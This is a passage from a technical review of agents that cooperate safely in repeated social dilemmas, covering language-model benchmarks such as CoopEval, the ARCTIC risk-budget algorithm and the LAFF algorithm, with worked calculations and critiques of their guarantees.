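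It is also unclear how much the penalties contributed. The training method is again GRPO, which compares each attempt's reward with the average for its group, so a penalty shared by the whole group cancels out. Arumugam and colleagues note this and say they compute exploitability separately for each attempt. However, their pseudocode subtracts a single penalty from every attempt in the group, so the penalty would cancel. If the experiments followed the pseudocode, any improvement came from practice against the training opponents, which included tit-for-tat and grim trigger.

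Further training could also reverse the gains. In Kuhn Poker, a three-card version of poker, Qwen's exploitability fell from 0.705 to 0 after 75 steps, then rose to 0.847 by the end of training. A developer would have to decide when to stop by measuring exploitability against the same limited pool.

### Changing the game around the agents

Most deployed language models have had no training specifically for social dilemmas, so it matters how well they reciprocate without it. In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested six models from 2024 and 2025, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash. They told each model to maximise its own points and paired the models in every combination in four games: the Prisoner's Dilemma, the Traveler's Dilemma, a public goods game and a game about trusting a partner with an investment.

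The models played each game once without any added mechanism and then with different mechanisms. Repetition lets the same players meet again. Reputation gives players new partners each round but shows them those partners' records. Mediation lets players have a third party with a publicly known plan choose their moves. Contracts let players agree on payments that depend on what each of them does. The models proposed the mediators and contracts and voted on them. In the table, 0 is the payoff when everyone defects and 1 is the payoff when everyone cooperates.

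| Mechanism | Average over all pairings | After better-scoring models spread |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Repetition | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Reputation, partners' own records | 0.32 | – |
| Reputation, with earlier partners' records too | 0.23 | – |
| Mediation | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contracts | 0.80 | 1.00 |

Repetition made a large difference, but the mixed population still missed about 40% of the possible gain. GPT-5.2, GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B were not even nice in Axelrod's sense, since they often defected in the first round of the repeated Traveler's Dilemma and public goods game. For the last column, Tewolde and colleagues simulated a population in which users move to whichever models score best. Cooperation became nearly universal with repetition because users left the models that handled it badly. This is encouraging about incentives, but an adversary doesn't leave the population because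 it scores badly.

Tewolde and colleagues also prove a result related to the folk theorem. With enough repetition, or with a suitable mediator or contract, rational players can sustain any outcome they all prefer to an equilibrium of the original game. Universal defection remains an equilibrium here too. They left testing models fine-tuned for these games to future work, so the benchmark contains neither an Advantage Alignment agent nor a trained exploiter.

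None of the trained agents, from LOLA to Safe Equilibrium Policy Optimization, has a guaranteed minimum payoff. Advantage Alignment has the best experimental support, which covers the incentive property for one small model in one game. A mediator can guarantee a minimum payoff even in a single round. The benchmark's Prisoner's Dilemma has payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0. Suppose the mediator cooperates for both players if both delegate to it, and defects for the one who delegated if only one does. A player who delegates gets 2 if the other also delegates and never less than its security value of 1, so it avoids the opening loss that tit-for-tat risks. A contract under which a lone defector pays the cooperator 2 points gives a higher guarantee, since a cooperator then earns 2 whatever the other player does. But an adversary can refuse to sign the contract, and both protections depend on someone outside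 the game to carry them out.

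## ARCTIC: cooperating within a fixed budget of risk

Without a mediator or an enforceable contract, an agent has to limit its losses through its own play. In one round of a Prisoner's Dilemma, an agent that cooperates with probability $a$ instead of defecting loses $a(P - S)$ in expectation against a defector, or $0.25a$ in the running example. So an agent whose expected total must never fall below its security total must defect with certainty in the first round, and in every later round as long as the opponent has only defected. If its partner is under the same restriction, both defect for the whole match and finish with 25 points each.

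Perfect safety greatly lowers scores only when neither player is willing to cooperate first. With a partner that plays tit-for-tat, the restriction hardly matters. The agent defects in the first round and gets 1 point, 0.75 above its security value. It can then safely cooperate in the second round, while tit-for-tat retaliates, and both cooperate from the third round on. Each finishes with 74.5 points, only half a point less than if both had played tit-for-tat.

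ARCTIC, the algorithm proposed by Roman and colleagues, is built around this problem. Its name stands for "Accumulating Risk Capital Through Investing in Cooperation", where risk capital means money an investor is willing to lose. The agent keeps a budget of points it can risk losing, draws on it to cooperate, and adds to it when cooperation benefits the agent.

### Risking only what has been won

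The budget comes from McCracken and Bowling's earlier work on opponents that are hard to predict. In their method, it limits how far the agent's expected payoff in the next round may fall below the security value. After each round, the agent calculates what its policy would earn on average against the move the opponent made, and adds that amount minus the security value to its budget. It also adds a small allowance every round, which they set at the largest possible one-round loss divided by the round number. In the running example, the allowances add up to about 1.3 points over 100 rounds, which is the most the agent can lose in expectation. The total keeps growing in longer matches, though more and more slowly, so their guarantee applies only to the long-run average.

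Ganzfried and Sandholm (2012), in *Safe opponent exploitation*, dispensed with the allowance. They had previously conjectured that no algorithm could exploit an opponent without putting the security value at risk, according to Jeary and Turrini (2023), in *Safe Opponent Exploitation For Epsilon Equilibrium Strategies*, and then disproved their own conjecture. One of their rules is called Risk What You've Won in Expectation. If $\epsilon_t$ is the budget before round $t$, $\pi_t$ the agent's policy for the round and $a_t$ the opponent's move, then

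$$\epsilon_{t+1} = \epsilon_t + E[u(\pi_t, a_t)] - v.$$

The agent may choose any policy whose expected payoff is at least $v - \epsilon_t$ against every possible move, so the budget never becomes negative. Adding up the formula over $n$ rounds shows that the expected total is at least $nv$ minus the initial budget. With an initial budget of zero, the agent is perfectly safe over a match of any length.

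Ganzfried and Sandholm's rule counts expected winnings because actual winnings include luck. For example, an agent might play two rounds of Rock-Paper-Scissors, scoring 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. It plays at random in the first round and wins one time in three. If it then risked the point it had won, it might follow its model of the opponent and play a predictable move in the second round. An opponent who predicted that move would win the point back. After a draw or a loss, the agent plays at random again and breaks even on average in the second round. Against such an opponent, its expected total is therefore −1/3, below the security value of 0. Under the rule, the lucky win adds nothing to the budget, because random play earns 0 on average against any move.

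Ganzfried and Sandholm designed the rule for zero-sum games, where the agent gets more than its security value only if the opponent makes a mistake, which they call a gift. The proof of the guaranteed minimum uses only the agent's own payoffs, so it also holds in social dilemmas. But in a social dilemma, a gift need not be a mistake. A partner who cooperates in the running example gives the agent 0.75 points, perhaps hoping for something in return. The agent can also encourage more gifts by using its budget to cooperate, which has no equivalent in a zero-sum game.

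In two-player zero-sum games, every equilibrium strategy is safe, but this isn't true of general-sum games. Nash equilibrium assumes that everyone behaves rationally, as Ganzfried (2022) points out in *Safe Equilibrium*. In the Stag Hunt, hunting the stag is an equilibrium strategy, yet it earns 0 if the partner stays away. Roman and colleagues overlook this when they claim in their first proposition that some strategy within epsilon of any given equilibrium is epsilon-safe. With an epsilon of 0.01, a strategy that close to the stag equilibrium hunts the stag at least 99% of the time. It can earn as little as 0.0025, although the security value is 0.25. ARCTIC itself doesn't depend on that proposition.

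### Two beliefs about the opponent

ARCTIC chooses its moves by responding to a belief about the opponent. Roman and colleagues call this belief policy-conditioned, because in it the opponent's behaviour depends on the policy ARCTIC adopts. This dependence is a mathematical device, since the players move at the same time and the opponent can't react to a choice it hasn't seen. It lets one formula cover both hostile and cooperative opponents.

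Under the adversarial belief $p^A$, the opponent always does whatever is worst for the agent given its chosen policy. The best response is to play safe, which means defecting in both the Prisoner's Dilemma and the Stag Hunt. Under the cooperation-promoting belief $p^C$, the opponent cooperates with probability $\beta$ in the present round. In all later rounds, it cooperates with a higher probability $\beta^+$ if the agent's present chance of cooperating is at least a threshold $x$, and with a lower probability $\beta^-$ otherwise. ARCTIC sets $\beta^+$ to 1 and $\beta^-$ to 0.

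The agent mixes the two beliefs, with its budget as the weight:

$$p = (1-\epsilon)\,p^A + \epsilon\,p^C.$$

Each round, the agent plays a best response to this mixture and then updates its risk budget $\epsilon$ by Ganzfried and Sandholm's formula, capping it at 1. The budget normally starts at zero, where the agent treats every opponent as an adversary. When the budget reaches 1, the agent expects cooperation to be rewarded.

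Roman and colleagues' third proposition bounds the risk of best-responding to the mixture. If payoffs lie between 0 and 1, replacing a fraction $\epsilon$ of the adversarial belief changes any policy's expected payoff by at most $\epsilon$. Under the mixture, a best response has an expected payoff at least as high as the safe policy's, which is at least $v$. Against a true adversary, the best response therefore gets at least $v - \epsilon$.

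This argument is sound for a single round, but ARCTIC's belief covers the rest of the match. In the running example with a discount factor of 0.9, which Roman and colleagues used in their simulations, cooperating with probability $\alpha \ge x$ costs $0.25\alpha$ now against a defector. The promised reward is 0.75 in each later round, or about 6.75 after discounting, and the agent gives it a weight of $\epsilon$. So cooperating is worthwhile when

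$$0.25\,\alpha \;\le\; 6.75\,\epsilon.$$

With $x = 1$, the agent cooperates fully once its budget reaches about 0.037. Suppose a designer starts it with a budget of 0.04 points. It cooperates in the first round and loses 0.25 points to a constant defector, about six times its budget. In a footnote, Roman and colleagues state that the guarantee weakens in proportion to the range of possible payoffs. That range is almost 10 here, because it covers a whole discounted match. But they base their claim that ARCTIC is safe on Ganzfried and Sandholm's results, which require the stake in each round to stay within the budget.

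After such a loss the budget is negative, and the agent defects until its partner has made up the difference, so the total overspending in this game can never exceed about 0.21 points. It would be easy to prevent by capping the chance of cooperating at $\epsilon/(P - S)$, which is $4\epsilon$ in the running example. This is the capped rule in the calculations below.

The threshold $x$ also affects how often the agent cooperates. Under the cooperative belief, the agent gets the full reward as soon as its chance of cooperating reaches $x$, and in the Prisoner's Dilemma any further increase lowers its payoff, so it cooperates with probability exactly $x$. Roman and colleagues note that $x$ should be 1 to bring about full cooperation, but they used 0.5 for their trained agents.

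### How quickly a small budget can grow

The central claim of the paper is that a small sacrifice of safety brings very large returns. The fifth proposition measures how much an epsilon-safe agent must give up with a cooperative partner. It assumes that a partner's cooperation in one round follows the agent's cooperation in the round before, and that the agent then gains at most $d$ times its own earlier chance of cooperating. Let $\alpha_t$ be that chance in round $t$, counting from 0. If the agent always stakes as much as it can, the proof gives the recurrence

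$$\alpha_k = \alpha_{k-1} + C\,\alpha_{k-2}, \qquad C = \frac{d}{P-S}.$$

This is the rule that generates the Fibonacci numbers, except for the factor $C$. Cooperation grows by a factor of $(1 + \sqrt{1 + 4C})/2$ per round, which is the golden ratio, 1.618, when $C$ is 1. At that rate, cooperation that starts at 0.01 reaches 1 after about ten rounds. The payoff lost during the cautious opening is the same whether the match lasts 100 rounds or 10,000.

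The proof contains two slips, both of which overstate how much the agent loses by being cautious. It starts the recurrence at $\epsilon$, but an agent that is allowed to lose $\epsilon$ can cooperate with probability $\epsilon/(P - S)$. In the running example this probability is four times as high, so with a budget of 0.01 and growth at the golden ratio, the agent would reach full cooperation in about seven rounds instead of ten. The last step also leaves out the security value that the agent earns during the opening rounds.

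A simplification in the proposition has the opposite effect. The bound is exact only if the agent's gain depends only on its earlier cooperation, but in the Prisoner's Dilemma each new act of cooperation also lowers the agent's payoff. With this loss included, the agent's level of cooperation in the running example can at best triple every two rounds, a growth factor of about 1.73 per round. The proposition's formula gives 2.30, because $d$ has to be 0.75 for its assumption to hold.

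The next table shows the capped rule with a budget of 0.01 and a partner that starts with no cooperation and then copies the agent's previous level of cooperation. Cooperation can be partial, and payoffs scale in proportion.

| Round | Budget before the round | Agent's cooperation | Partner's cooperation | Agent's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0.04 | 0.28 |
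| 3 | 0.03 | 0.12 | 0 | 0.22 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0.12 | 0.34 |
| 5 | 0.09 | 0.36 | 0 | 0.16 |
| 6 | 0 | 0 | 0.36 | 0.52 |
| 7 | 0.27 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 8 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 1 | 0.98 |
| 9 | 0.75 | 1 | 0.08 | 0.06 |
| 10 | 0.56 | 1 | 1 | 0.75 |

From the tenth round on, both cooperate fully. The agent finishes 100 rounds with about 71 points, compared with 74.25 if it had cooperated from the start. No opponent could have made it lose more than 0.01 in expectation.

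This depends, however, on the partner seeing a cooperation level of 4% and answering with 4% of its own. Roman and colleagues say that the opponent in their cooperative belief can view the agent's intended probabilities, but an ordinary tit-for-tat player sees only moves. If the partner opens with a defection and then copies the agent's previous move, it behaves exactly like a constant defector until the agent cooperates. The agent loses 0.25 each time it cooperates against a constant defector, so if it may lose only 0.01 in total, it can have at most a 4% chance of ever cooperating. In the other 96% of matches, both players defect in every round, however long the match. The agent's expected total over 100 rounds is about 27 points instead of 71.

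So the compounding works when cooperation comes in small amounts that a partner can observe, such as contributions to a shared fund or catches of fish. If cooperation is all or nothing, the agent needs an initial budget large enough to cover one full act of cooperation. In the running example that is 0.25, the same amount that tit-for-tat risks over a match. With $x = 1$ and an initial budget of 0.25, ARCTIC would score 75 with a copy of itself and 24.75 against a constant defector, the same scores as tit-for-tat.

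### Simulated and trained agents

Roman and colleagues first simulated the algorithm directly, over 100 rounds with random errors in 5% of moves. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the agent soon cooperated at rate $x$ with tit-for-tat and hardly at all with an adversary. Cooperation between two copies of ARCTIC grew more slowly. The errors helped, since two copies that start with empty budgets and make no errors would never begin to cooperate.

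They then gave neural networks the cooperative belief by training them in a world where it was true. Opponents in that world received both players' rewards as long as the agent had recently been cooperative enough, and only their own otherwise. The ARCTIC agents also took their current budget as an input. The table gives ARCTIC's average score over 100 rounds, with the initial budget in brackets. The standard learner had no special training, and the unprotected cooperator was trained with the cooperative belief alone.

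| ARCTIC's opponent | Prisoner's Dilemma (0) | Prisoner's Dilemma (1) | Stag Hunt (0) | Stag Hunt (1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversary | 24.82 | 24.64 | 24.85 | 24.60 |
| A copy of itself | 34.12 | 45.35 | 27.02 | 73.36 |
| Standard learner | 24.83 | 24.65 | 94.31 | 95.19 |
| Unprotected cooperator | 57.84 | 56.23 | 93.52 | 94.56 |

Against the adversary, ARCTIC stayed within half a point of its security total of 25 in every case. The unprotected cooperator scored 9.89 against the same adversary in the Prisoner's Dilemma and 0.34 in the Stag Hunt. A perfectly safe agent would have scored 25 or more, so the networks followed the rule only approximately. With an initial budget of zero, ARCTIC fell 0.18 points short in the Prisoner's Dilemma, which corresponds to a little less than one cooperative move per match.

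Cooperation between copies was much weaker. Calculating from the payoffs, two ARCTIC agents each cooperated in about 18% of rounds in the Prisoner's Dilemma, or 41% with the larger initial budget. The choice of $x = 0.5$ explains part of this, because two players who each cooperate half the time can expect only 50 points. In the Stag Hunt, two copies that started with an empty budget scored barely more than they would have by always hunting hares. An initial budget of 1 raised their score to 73.36 and increased the loss against the adversary by only 0.25 points.

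ARCTIC got its high scores with the standard learner in the Stag Hunt partly in ways that hurt the learner. ARCTIC hunted hares in about a fifth of the rounds, leaving the learner to hunt the stag alone, so the learner got 78.61 points while ARCTIC got 94.31.

The scores with the unprotected cooperator are weaker evidence of mutual trust than they seem. By the same calculation, that agent cooperated in about 60% of Prisoner's Dilemma rounds with every opponent, including the adversary. ARCTIC cooperated with it about half the time and got 57.84 points, whereas the standard learner defected and got 70.29.

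The tables don't include tit-for-tat, but its scores without noise can be calculated. Against the adversary, it would score 24.75 in both games, within 0.1 points of ARCTIC's best score. Against a copy of itself, it would score 75 in the Prisoner's Dilemma and 100 in the Stag Hunt, far more than ARCTIC scores against its own copy. The paper was motivated by the lack of safe agents for social dilemmas, but tit-for-tat is already very nearly safe in the two games it tests.

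The comparison is unfair to ARCTIC in one way, because a tit-for-tat player knows in advance which move to copy, while these networks had to learn how to play from rewards. The reported averages also cover only three training runs. A better test, which Roman and colleagues didn't run, would use games in which tit-for-tat's loss has no limit. In two such games, the Prisoner's Dilemma with P = 0.6 and Duersch and colleagues' version of Chicken, tit-for-tat scored as little as 50 points and 1 point, respectively. The capped rule would guarantee at least 60 and 100 points, minus the initial budget, because it falls back on the safe strategy whether or not that strategy is defection.

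### What a self-interested partner can take

Roman and colleagues concede that the guaranteed minimum doesn't protect ARCTIC's fair share. In the running example, an exploiter can take almost everything above the security value.

Suppose $x$ is 1. When both players cooperate, ARCTIC's budget rises by 0.5, and when only ARCTIC cooperates, it falls by 0.25. A partner can therefore defect twice for every time it cooperates without exhausting the budget. It must cooperate in the first round, when ARCTIC does not, and can then repeat two defections and one cooperation for the other 99 rounds. The partner finishes with 90.75 points and ARCTIC with 25.75. The partner would have got less than 75 by cooperating throughout.

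ARCTIC thus rewards a partner for treating it badly. It has no incentive property, and a calculating opponent earns more against it than the roughly 0.85 per round that Press and Dyson's extorter gets with a factor of 3. Tit-for-tat would have retaliated against each of those defections. The cap on the budget limits how much an opponent can take back after a long period of cooperation, since ARCTIC never has more than 1 point at risk. But the opponent can refill the budget whenever it likes. Deterring the opponent would take a threat to its payoff, which LAFF adds.

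### What the agent has to know

ARCTIC's first requirement is an accurate security value, because it measures every gain against that value. If the agent's estimate is too low, the agent will count ordinary payoffs as gains and risk them. Suppose the agent in the running example takes the security value to be 0.2 instead of 0.25. Each round of mutual defection then appears to gain 0.05, so the agent can cooperate once in every five or six rounds with an opponent that always defects, and its true shortfall grows throughout the match.

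ARCTIC also needs to recognise cooperation. For the trained agents, Roman and colleagues counted a step as cooperative if the reward was above the security value. That works when each round is a complete exchange, but a reward in a game like Gathering may reflect a lucky position or a rival knocked out earlier. When several kinds of cooperation are possible, two agents may attempt different ones. Roman and colleagues suggest that designers would have to agree on one or build agents that adapt.

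As written, the update uses the opponent's mixed strategy, the exact probability it assigns to each move, which an agent rarely sees. This requirement is the easiest to drop, since McCracken and Bowling's version uses only the opponent's observed move and the guarantee still holds.

The problem is harder in Markov games, because one move can do lasting damage. If cooperating once lets an opponent ruin a fishery, the agent also risks everything it could have earned from the fish afterwards. A budget that covered only the immediate loss would not protect the agent.

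### Later work on trust and exploitation

*Safe Exploitative Play with Untrusted Type Beliefs* (Li, Handina et al., 2024) studies how far an agent should trust a possibly wrong prediction about its opponent. It compares two measures of how far the agent falls short of the best response to what the opponent actually does. The missed opportunity is the largest shortfall when the prediction is correct, and the risk is the largest shortfall when the prediction can be wrong by any amount.

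In Matching Pennies, where the winner gains 1 point and the loser loses 1, random play misses an opportunity of 1 and carries a risk of 1. Trusting the prediction completely reduces the missed opportunity to 0 but raises the risk to 2. If the agent follows the prediction with weight $\lambda$ and otherwise plays at random, it misses $1 - \lambda$ and risks $1 + \lambda$. The sum is always 2, and Li and colleagues prove that no strategy can make it smaller. They also derive upper and lower limits for other games, including games that unfold over time.

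The Stag Hunt has a similar trade-off in a single round. An agent that expects its partner to hunt the stag, and joins in with probability $\lambda$, forgoes $0.25(1 - \lambda)$ if its prediction is right and loses $0.25\lambda$ if it is wrong. A single-round Prisoner's Dilemma has no such trade-off, because defection is the best reply to any prediction. Trust becomes valuable in the Prisoner's Dilemma only when the partner may respond to it in later rounds, an effect ARCTIC tries to use.

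ARCTIC uses $\epsilon$ both as the probability that the partner is cooperative and as the number of points the agent may lose, which causes the overspending described earlier. In *Safely Using Predictions in General-Sum Normal Form Games*, Damer and Gini use separate settings for the agent's confidence in a prediction and for its safety margin, the loss it will tolerate. *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits* (2026) uses an older poker technique, similar to ARCTIC's mixture, which assumes that the opponent follows a model with some probability and may otherwise play whatever hurts the agent most. It then calculates the most an opponent could take from each candidate strategy and limits that loss. The same check would have shown that ARCTIC was risking 0.25 points on a budget of 0.04.

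Other researchers have relaxed the need to know the security value. In large poker games nobody can compute an exact equilibrium, so the starting strategy is slightly exploitable. Jeary and Turrini therefore replace the security value with the worst result that the agent's starting strategy could suffer. The agent plays that strategy until it has collected enough gifts to cover the possible loss from switching to a best response against its model of the opponent. This minimum is lower than the security value, but calculating it only requires finding the most damaging reply to one known strategy. Ge, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Safe and Robust Subgame Exploitation in Imperfect Information Games*, likewise consider the traditional standard too strict, because strategies not meant to exploit anyone may already be exploitable. For a social dilemma, a designer could similarly choose a cautious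 policy that is easy to analyse and use its worst case as the minimum.

Safety also restricts what an agent can find out. *Safe Observation Capacity for Opponent Exploitation under Showdown Censoring* (Guo, 2026) considers poker players who fold without revealing their cards. An agent that learns only from the hands it sees gets a biased picture, and more hands of the same kind won't correct it, so it has to play some hands through to the end on purpose. Guo proves that these probes preserve the guaranteed minimum, even against an opponent that adapts, if the agent chooses them only from policies that respect that minimum. In one experiment with a million hands against an opponent who folded too often, adding safe probes raised the gain the agent could certify from 0.485 to 0.692.

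Guo also shows that a perfectly safe agent cannot obtain some information, and that the chance of obtaining it grows in proportion to the allowed loss when that loss is small. One example is whether a wary partner will return cooperation. In the running example, an agent that may lose 0.01 points in each round can cooperate 4% of the time, so it waits 25 rounds on average before it first tests a partner that has only defected. Its expected loss by then is 0.25 points, as much as it would have risked by cooperating in the first round.

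## LAFF: making exploitation unprofitable while still adapting

ARCTIC's budget limits what an agent can lose, but it also lets a partner earn more by defecting in two rounds out of three than by cooperating. *Balancing Adaptability and Non-exploitability in Repeated Games*, by DiGiovanni and Tewari, proposes LAFF (Lead and Follow Fairly), which addresses this incentive by punishing opponents who hold it below its fair share. LAFF also tries to earn as much as it can from each kind of opponent.

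### Earlier algorithms with a minimum payoff

In 2004, Rob Powers and Yoav Shoham proposed three requirements for learning agents in repeated games. An agent should play nearly as well as possible against a chosen class of opponents. When it plays a copy of itself, it should reach an efficient outcome, meaning one that neither player could improve on without hurting the other. It should average close to its security value against any other opponent.

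The Manipulator algorithm first commits to the strategy that would give it the highest payoff if the opponent played a best response. If its payoffs fall short of that target, it switches to reinforcement learning, with an override that protects its security value.

Chakraborty and Stone pursued similar aims with CMLeS. In *Convergence, Targeted Optimality, and Safety in Multiagent Learning* (2010), they objected that earlier algorithms gave no payoff guarantees against an arbitrary opponent whose strategy keeps changing. CMLeS aims to play near-optimally against opponents with limited memory and safely against all others.

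DiGiovanni and Tewari say that earlier algorithms of this kind have only long-run guarantees, which don't limit the loss in a match of a given length.

*Towards Minimizing Disappointment in Repeated Games* (Crandall, 2014) measures algorithms by their "disappointment". An agent minimises disappointment by maximising its payoff, taking into account how its partner reacts. Crandall shows that no algorithm can be sure of eliminating disappointment against an unknown partner, but that an algorithm can keep it low with many kinds of partner. His algorithm S++ switches between leading (committing to a strategy and letting the partner adapt) and following (adapting to the partner). The evidence for S++ is mainly its strong test results.

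Powers and Shoham's first requirement conflicts with deterring exploitation. The bully in Chicken, which always goes straight, uses no memory, so it belongs to the class of opponents with limited memory. Any algorithm that guarantees a best response to every opponent in this class must therefore yield to the bully. S++ has the same weakness because of its following part. To avoid yielding, LAFF has to give up the best response against some opponents.

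### What counts as doing well

LAFF has access to both players' payoffs. The players can also see a shared random signal, such as a coin flip, which they can use to decide whose turn it is. The algorithm has a different target for each class of opponent. The last column of the table applies to the running example, assuming players remember one round.

| Opponent | How it behaves | LAFF's target | Running example |
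|---|---|---|---|
| Bounded memory | Follows a fixed rule based on the last few rounds | Average payoff of a best response | Depends on the rule |
| Unconditional follower | Learns a best response to any policy that LAFF settles on | The most LAFF can demand and enforce | Almost 0.83 |
| Conditional follower | Does the same, but only if this earns it its fair share | LAFF's fair share | 0.75 |
| Adversarial | Anything at all | LAFF's security value | 0.25 |

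The fair share comes from the egalitarian bargaining solution, provided that LAFF can enforce it. Suppose the solution gives the opponent $u_2$ per round, the opponent's security value is $v_2$, and the most it can gain from one deviation is $r$. With a memory of $K$ rounds, LAFF can punish a deviation for $K$ rounds, so it requires

$$K u_2 \;\ge\; K v_2 + r + \varepsilon,$$

where $\varepsilon$ is a small margin. In the running example, a defection gains the opponent 0.25 and each round of punishment costs it 0.5, so one round is enough. In this game, LAFF's way of enforcing fairness is therefore tit-for-tat.

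LAFF's target for unconditional followers is less friendly. With the same one-round punishment, LAFF can require the follower to always cooperate while LAFF cooperates in only two thirds of the rounds. LAFF's average payoff is then almost 0.83 and the follower's is slightly more than 0.5. With a longer memory, LAFF could threaten longer punishments and push the follower's payoff closer to 0.25.

The bounded-memory class includes only strategies that have some chance of taking every action in every situation, which excludes grim trigger. LAFF begins by experimenting, so against a true grim trigger it would almost certainly defect early and get 0.25 per round from then on, whereas tit-for-tat would get 0.75.

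### Searching through six stages

LAFF tries its sub-algorithms in a fixed order, starting with the one that has the highest target. It keeps each one for as long as the payoffs are consistent with that target.

| Stage | Sub-algorithm | Target in the running example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Conditional Follower | 0.83 |
| 2 | Bully Leader | 0.83 |
| 3 | Conditional Follower | 0.75 |
| 4 | Egalitarian Leader | 0.75 |
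| 5 | Conditional Follower | 0.25 |
| 6 | Conditional Maximin | None, as this is the last stage |

At regular intervals, LAFF compares its average payoff in the current stage with a threshold: the target minus an allowance for bad luck and slow learners. The allowance shrinks as the stage goes on. If the average is below the threshold, LAFF moves to the next stage and never returns to the earlier one.

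Egalitarian Leader plays LAFF's part of the fair solution and punishes deviations. Bully Leader uses the same kind of threat and differs only in playing its part of the more demanding solution.

Conditional Follower starts as a standard reinforcement learner. It tries the available actions and learns which earn the most reward, so against an unconditional cooperator it learns to defect and gets 1 per round. It also tests for exploitation, that is, whether the opponent is holding it below its fair share. If its average reward falls below a fairness threshold, after allowing for reward lost while learning, it switches to Egalitarian Leader and keeps playing that way in all its later stages. The designer chooses the threshold, and DiGiovanni and Tewari set it at LAFF's enforceable fair share in their experiments.

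Conditional Maximin tracks the opponent's payoff while playing the strategy that guarantees LAFF its security value. If the opponent averages about its fair share or more, LAFF treats this as exploitation and plays Egalitarian Leader for the rest of the game.

The order matters against an extorter like Press and Dyson's. With an extortion factor of 3, the best response in the running example earns 0.45, below the threshold of 0.75. An ordinary learner would accept that payoff, but LAFF would detect the shortfall and retaliate, so the extorter would lose most of the gain it sought.

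### The two guarantees

The first part of the theorem bounds regret, the amount by which LAFF's total falls short of the target for the opponent's class. With high probability, regret over $T$ rounds grows no faster than about $T^{2/3}$, so the average shortfall per round tends to zero. The result covers followers of both kinds, bounded-memory opponents against whom LAFF's best response earns it at least the fairness threshold, and adversaries who would not do too well against LAFF's safest strategy.

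The second part concerns exploiters, meaning bounded-memory opponents against which LAFF can't get close to its threshold. If an enforceable fair solution exists, then with high probability such an opponent's average payoff can't stay above its fair share by any fixed amount in the long run. Its regret relative to any payoff above that share therefore grows linearly. This holds because LAFF detects the exploitation while most of the match remains, then plays a policy against which no opponent can average much more than its fair share.

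The formal definition also requires that the opponent would get more than its fair share if LAFF played its safest strategy. That never happens in the Prisoner's Dilemma, because constant defection leaves the opponent with at most 0.25. The conclusion still seems to hold there, because the exploiter gets less than its fair share if LAFF ends up defecting all the time.

For the same reason, LAFF is safe in the long run against every opponent in the running example, since no adversary can profit from constant defection. But the protection comes slowly. Ignoring constants and a factor that grows with the number of situations LAFF distinguishes, $T^{2/3}$ is about 22 points in a 100-round match, nearly the whole security total of 25. Over 200,000 rounds it is about 3,400 points, or 0.017 per round. Tit-for-tat never loses more than 0.25 points in total in this game.

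In Chicken, the restriction on adversaries matters much more. In DiGiovanni and Tewari's version, the fair solution is for a coin to decide who yields in each round. LAFF needs no extra punishment to enforce this and follows the coin whatever the opponent does. An opponent that always goes straight then gets 1 in half the rounds and 0 in the rest. Its average of 0.5 is less than the 0.625 it would get by following the coin, so bullying leaves it worse off.

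But LAFF gets 0.25 in half the rounds and 0 in the rest, for an average of 0.125, which is half its security value. The last stage doesn't help, because Conditional Maximin begins by yielding, detects that the opponent is getting 1 per round, and goes back to following the coin for the rest of the game. The shortfall of 0.125 per round lasts as long as the opponent keeps going straight. An adversary has reason to do so indefinitely, although an opponent that cares about its own payoff has a reason to stop.

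No algorithm can avoid this choice, because in this game the action that keeps an agent safe also rewards the bully. LAFF does not reward the bully, whereas an agent that never risks more than its budget would yield.

### LAFF in competition

DiGiovanni and Tewari tested LAFF in 11 games, with matches of 200,000 rounds and 50 trials. In most games LAFF's regret levelled off, while the regret of an exploiter called Bully kept growing. They left four games out when measuring Bully's regret because Bully's demands in those games matched the fair solution. In three games LAFF's regret also grew linearly, both against a simple learner and against a forgiving version of tit-for-tat. DiGiovanni and Tewari suggest that this is because the thresholds for changing stage are hard to set, or because even 200,000 rounds may be too few.

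They also ran a round-robin tournament with seven other algorithms. The next table shows average payoffs per round when Bully was the first player.

| Opponent of Bully | Opponent's average | Bully's average |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning (a standard reinforcement learner) | 0.63 | 0.91 |
| S++ | 0.61 | 0.86 |
| Manipulator | 0.60 | 0.83 |
| Forgiving tit-for-tat | 0.55 | 0.72 |
| LAFF | 0.49 | 0.61 |

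LAFF held Bully to the lowest score in this table, but it got 0.14 per round less than the learner that gave in. If Bully's designer would have chosen Bully regardless, LAFF gained nothing by giving up that payoff. The sacrifice makes sense only if the people choosing algorithms know that they may face LAFF and choose something else as a result.

Among the eight algorithms, the best choice against LAFF was LAFF itself, so if both sides used it, neither could gain by switching to another algorithm in the pool. Two copies averaged 0.77 and 0.74 in the two roles. The margin was small, as a learner called M-Qubed averaged 0.76 and 0.72 in LAFF's place. Bully paired with Q-learning was also an equilibrium, but if two designers both chose Bully, they would get only 0.48 and 0.44.

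In a simulated population where better-scoring algorithms spread, LAFF took over the whole population when results were averaged over 1,000 runs. All this evidence comes from tests against a fixed pool of rivals. Nobody trained a new opponent to look for weaknesses in LAFF, the way Piche and colleagues did with their language models.

### Why ordinary regret penalises cooperation

LAFF's guarantee uses a separate target for each class because the usual measure, external regret, is misleading for reciprocal play. It holds the opponent's moves fixed. As in the grim trigger example, two players who cooperate for 100 rounds each earn 75 but have a regret of 25, because defecting against the same moves would have earned 100. Two players who defect throughout each earn 25 and have no regret, because defection was the best reply.

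This affects training as well as scoring. Many learning algorithms are designed to reduce external regret, and in the Prisoner's Dilemma two such learners end up defecting. *Regret Minimization with Adaptive Opponents in Repeated Games* gives an example in which they get 0.2 per round, while two tit-for-tat players get 0.6 but their regret grows every round.

A better comparison would replay the whole match with a different strategy and let the opponent respond. Loftin and Oliehoek (2022), in *On the Impossibility of Learning to Cooperate with Adaptive Partner Strategies in Repeated Games*, call the difference in payoff adaptive regret. They ask whether any learner that knows the payoffs but not its opponent's strategy can eliminate this regret.

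Bob can easily make it impossible by holding a grudge. Suppose Alice gets 2 when she and Bob match on either of two actions, and Bob also has a safe action that always gives her 1. One version of Bob switches permanently to the safe action if Alice ever plays the second action, and another does so if she ever plays the first. Alice has to guess which version she faces, so the highest expected payoff she can guarantee is 1.5.

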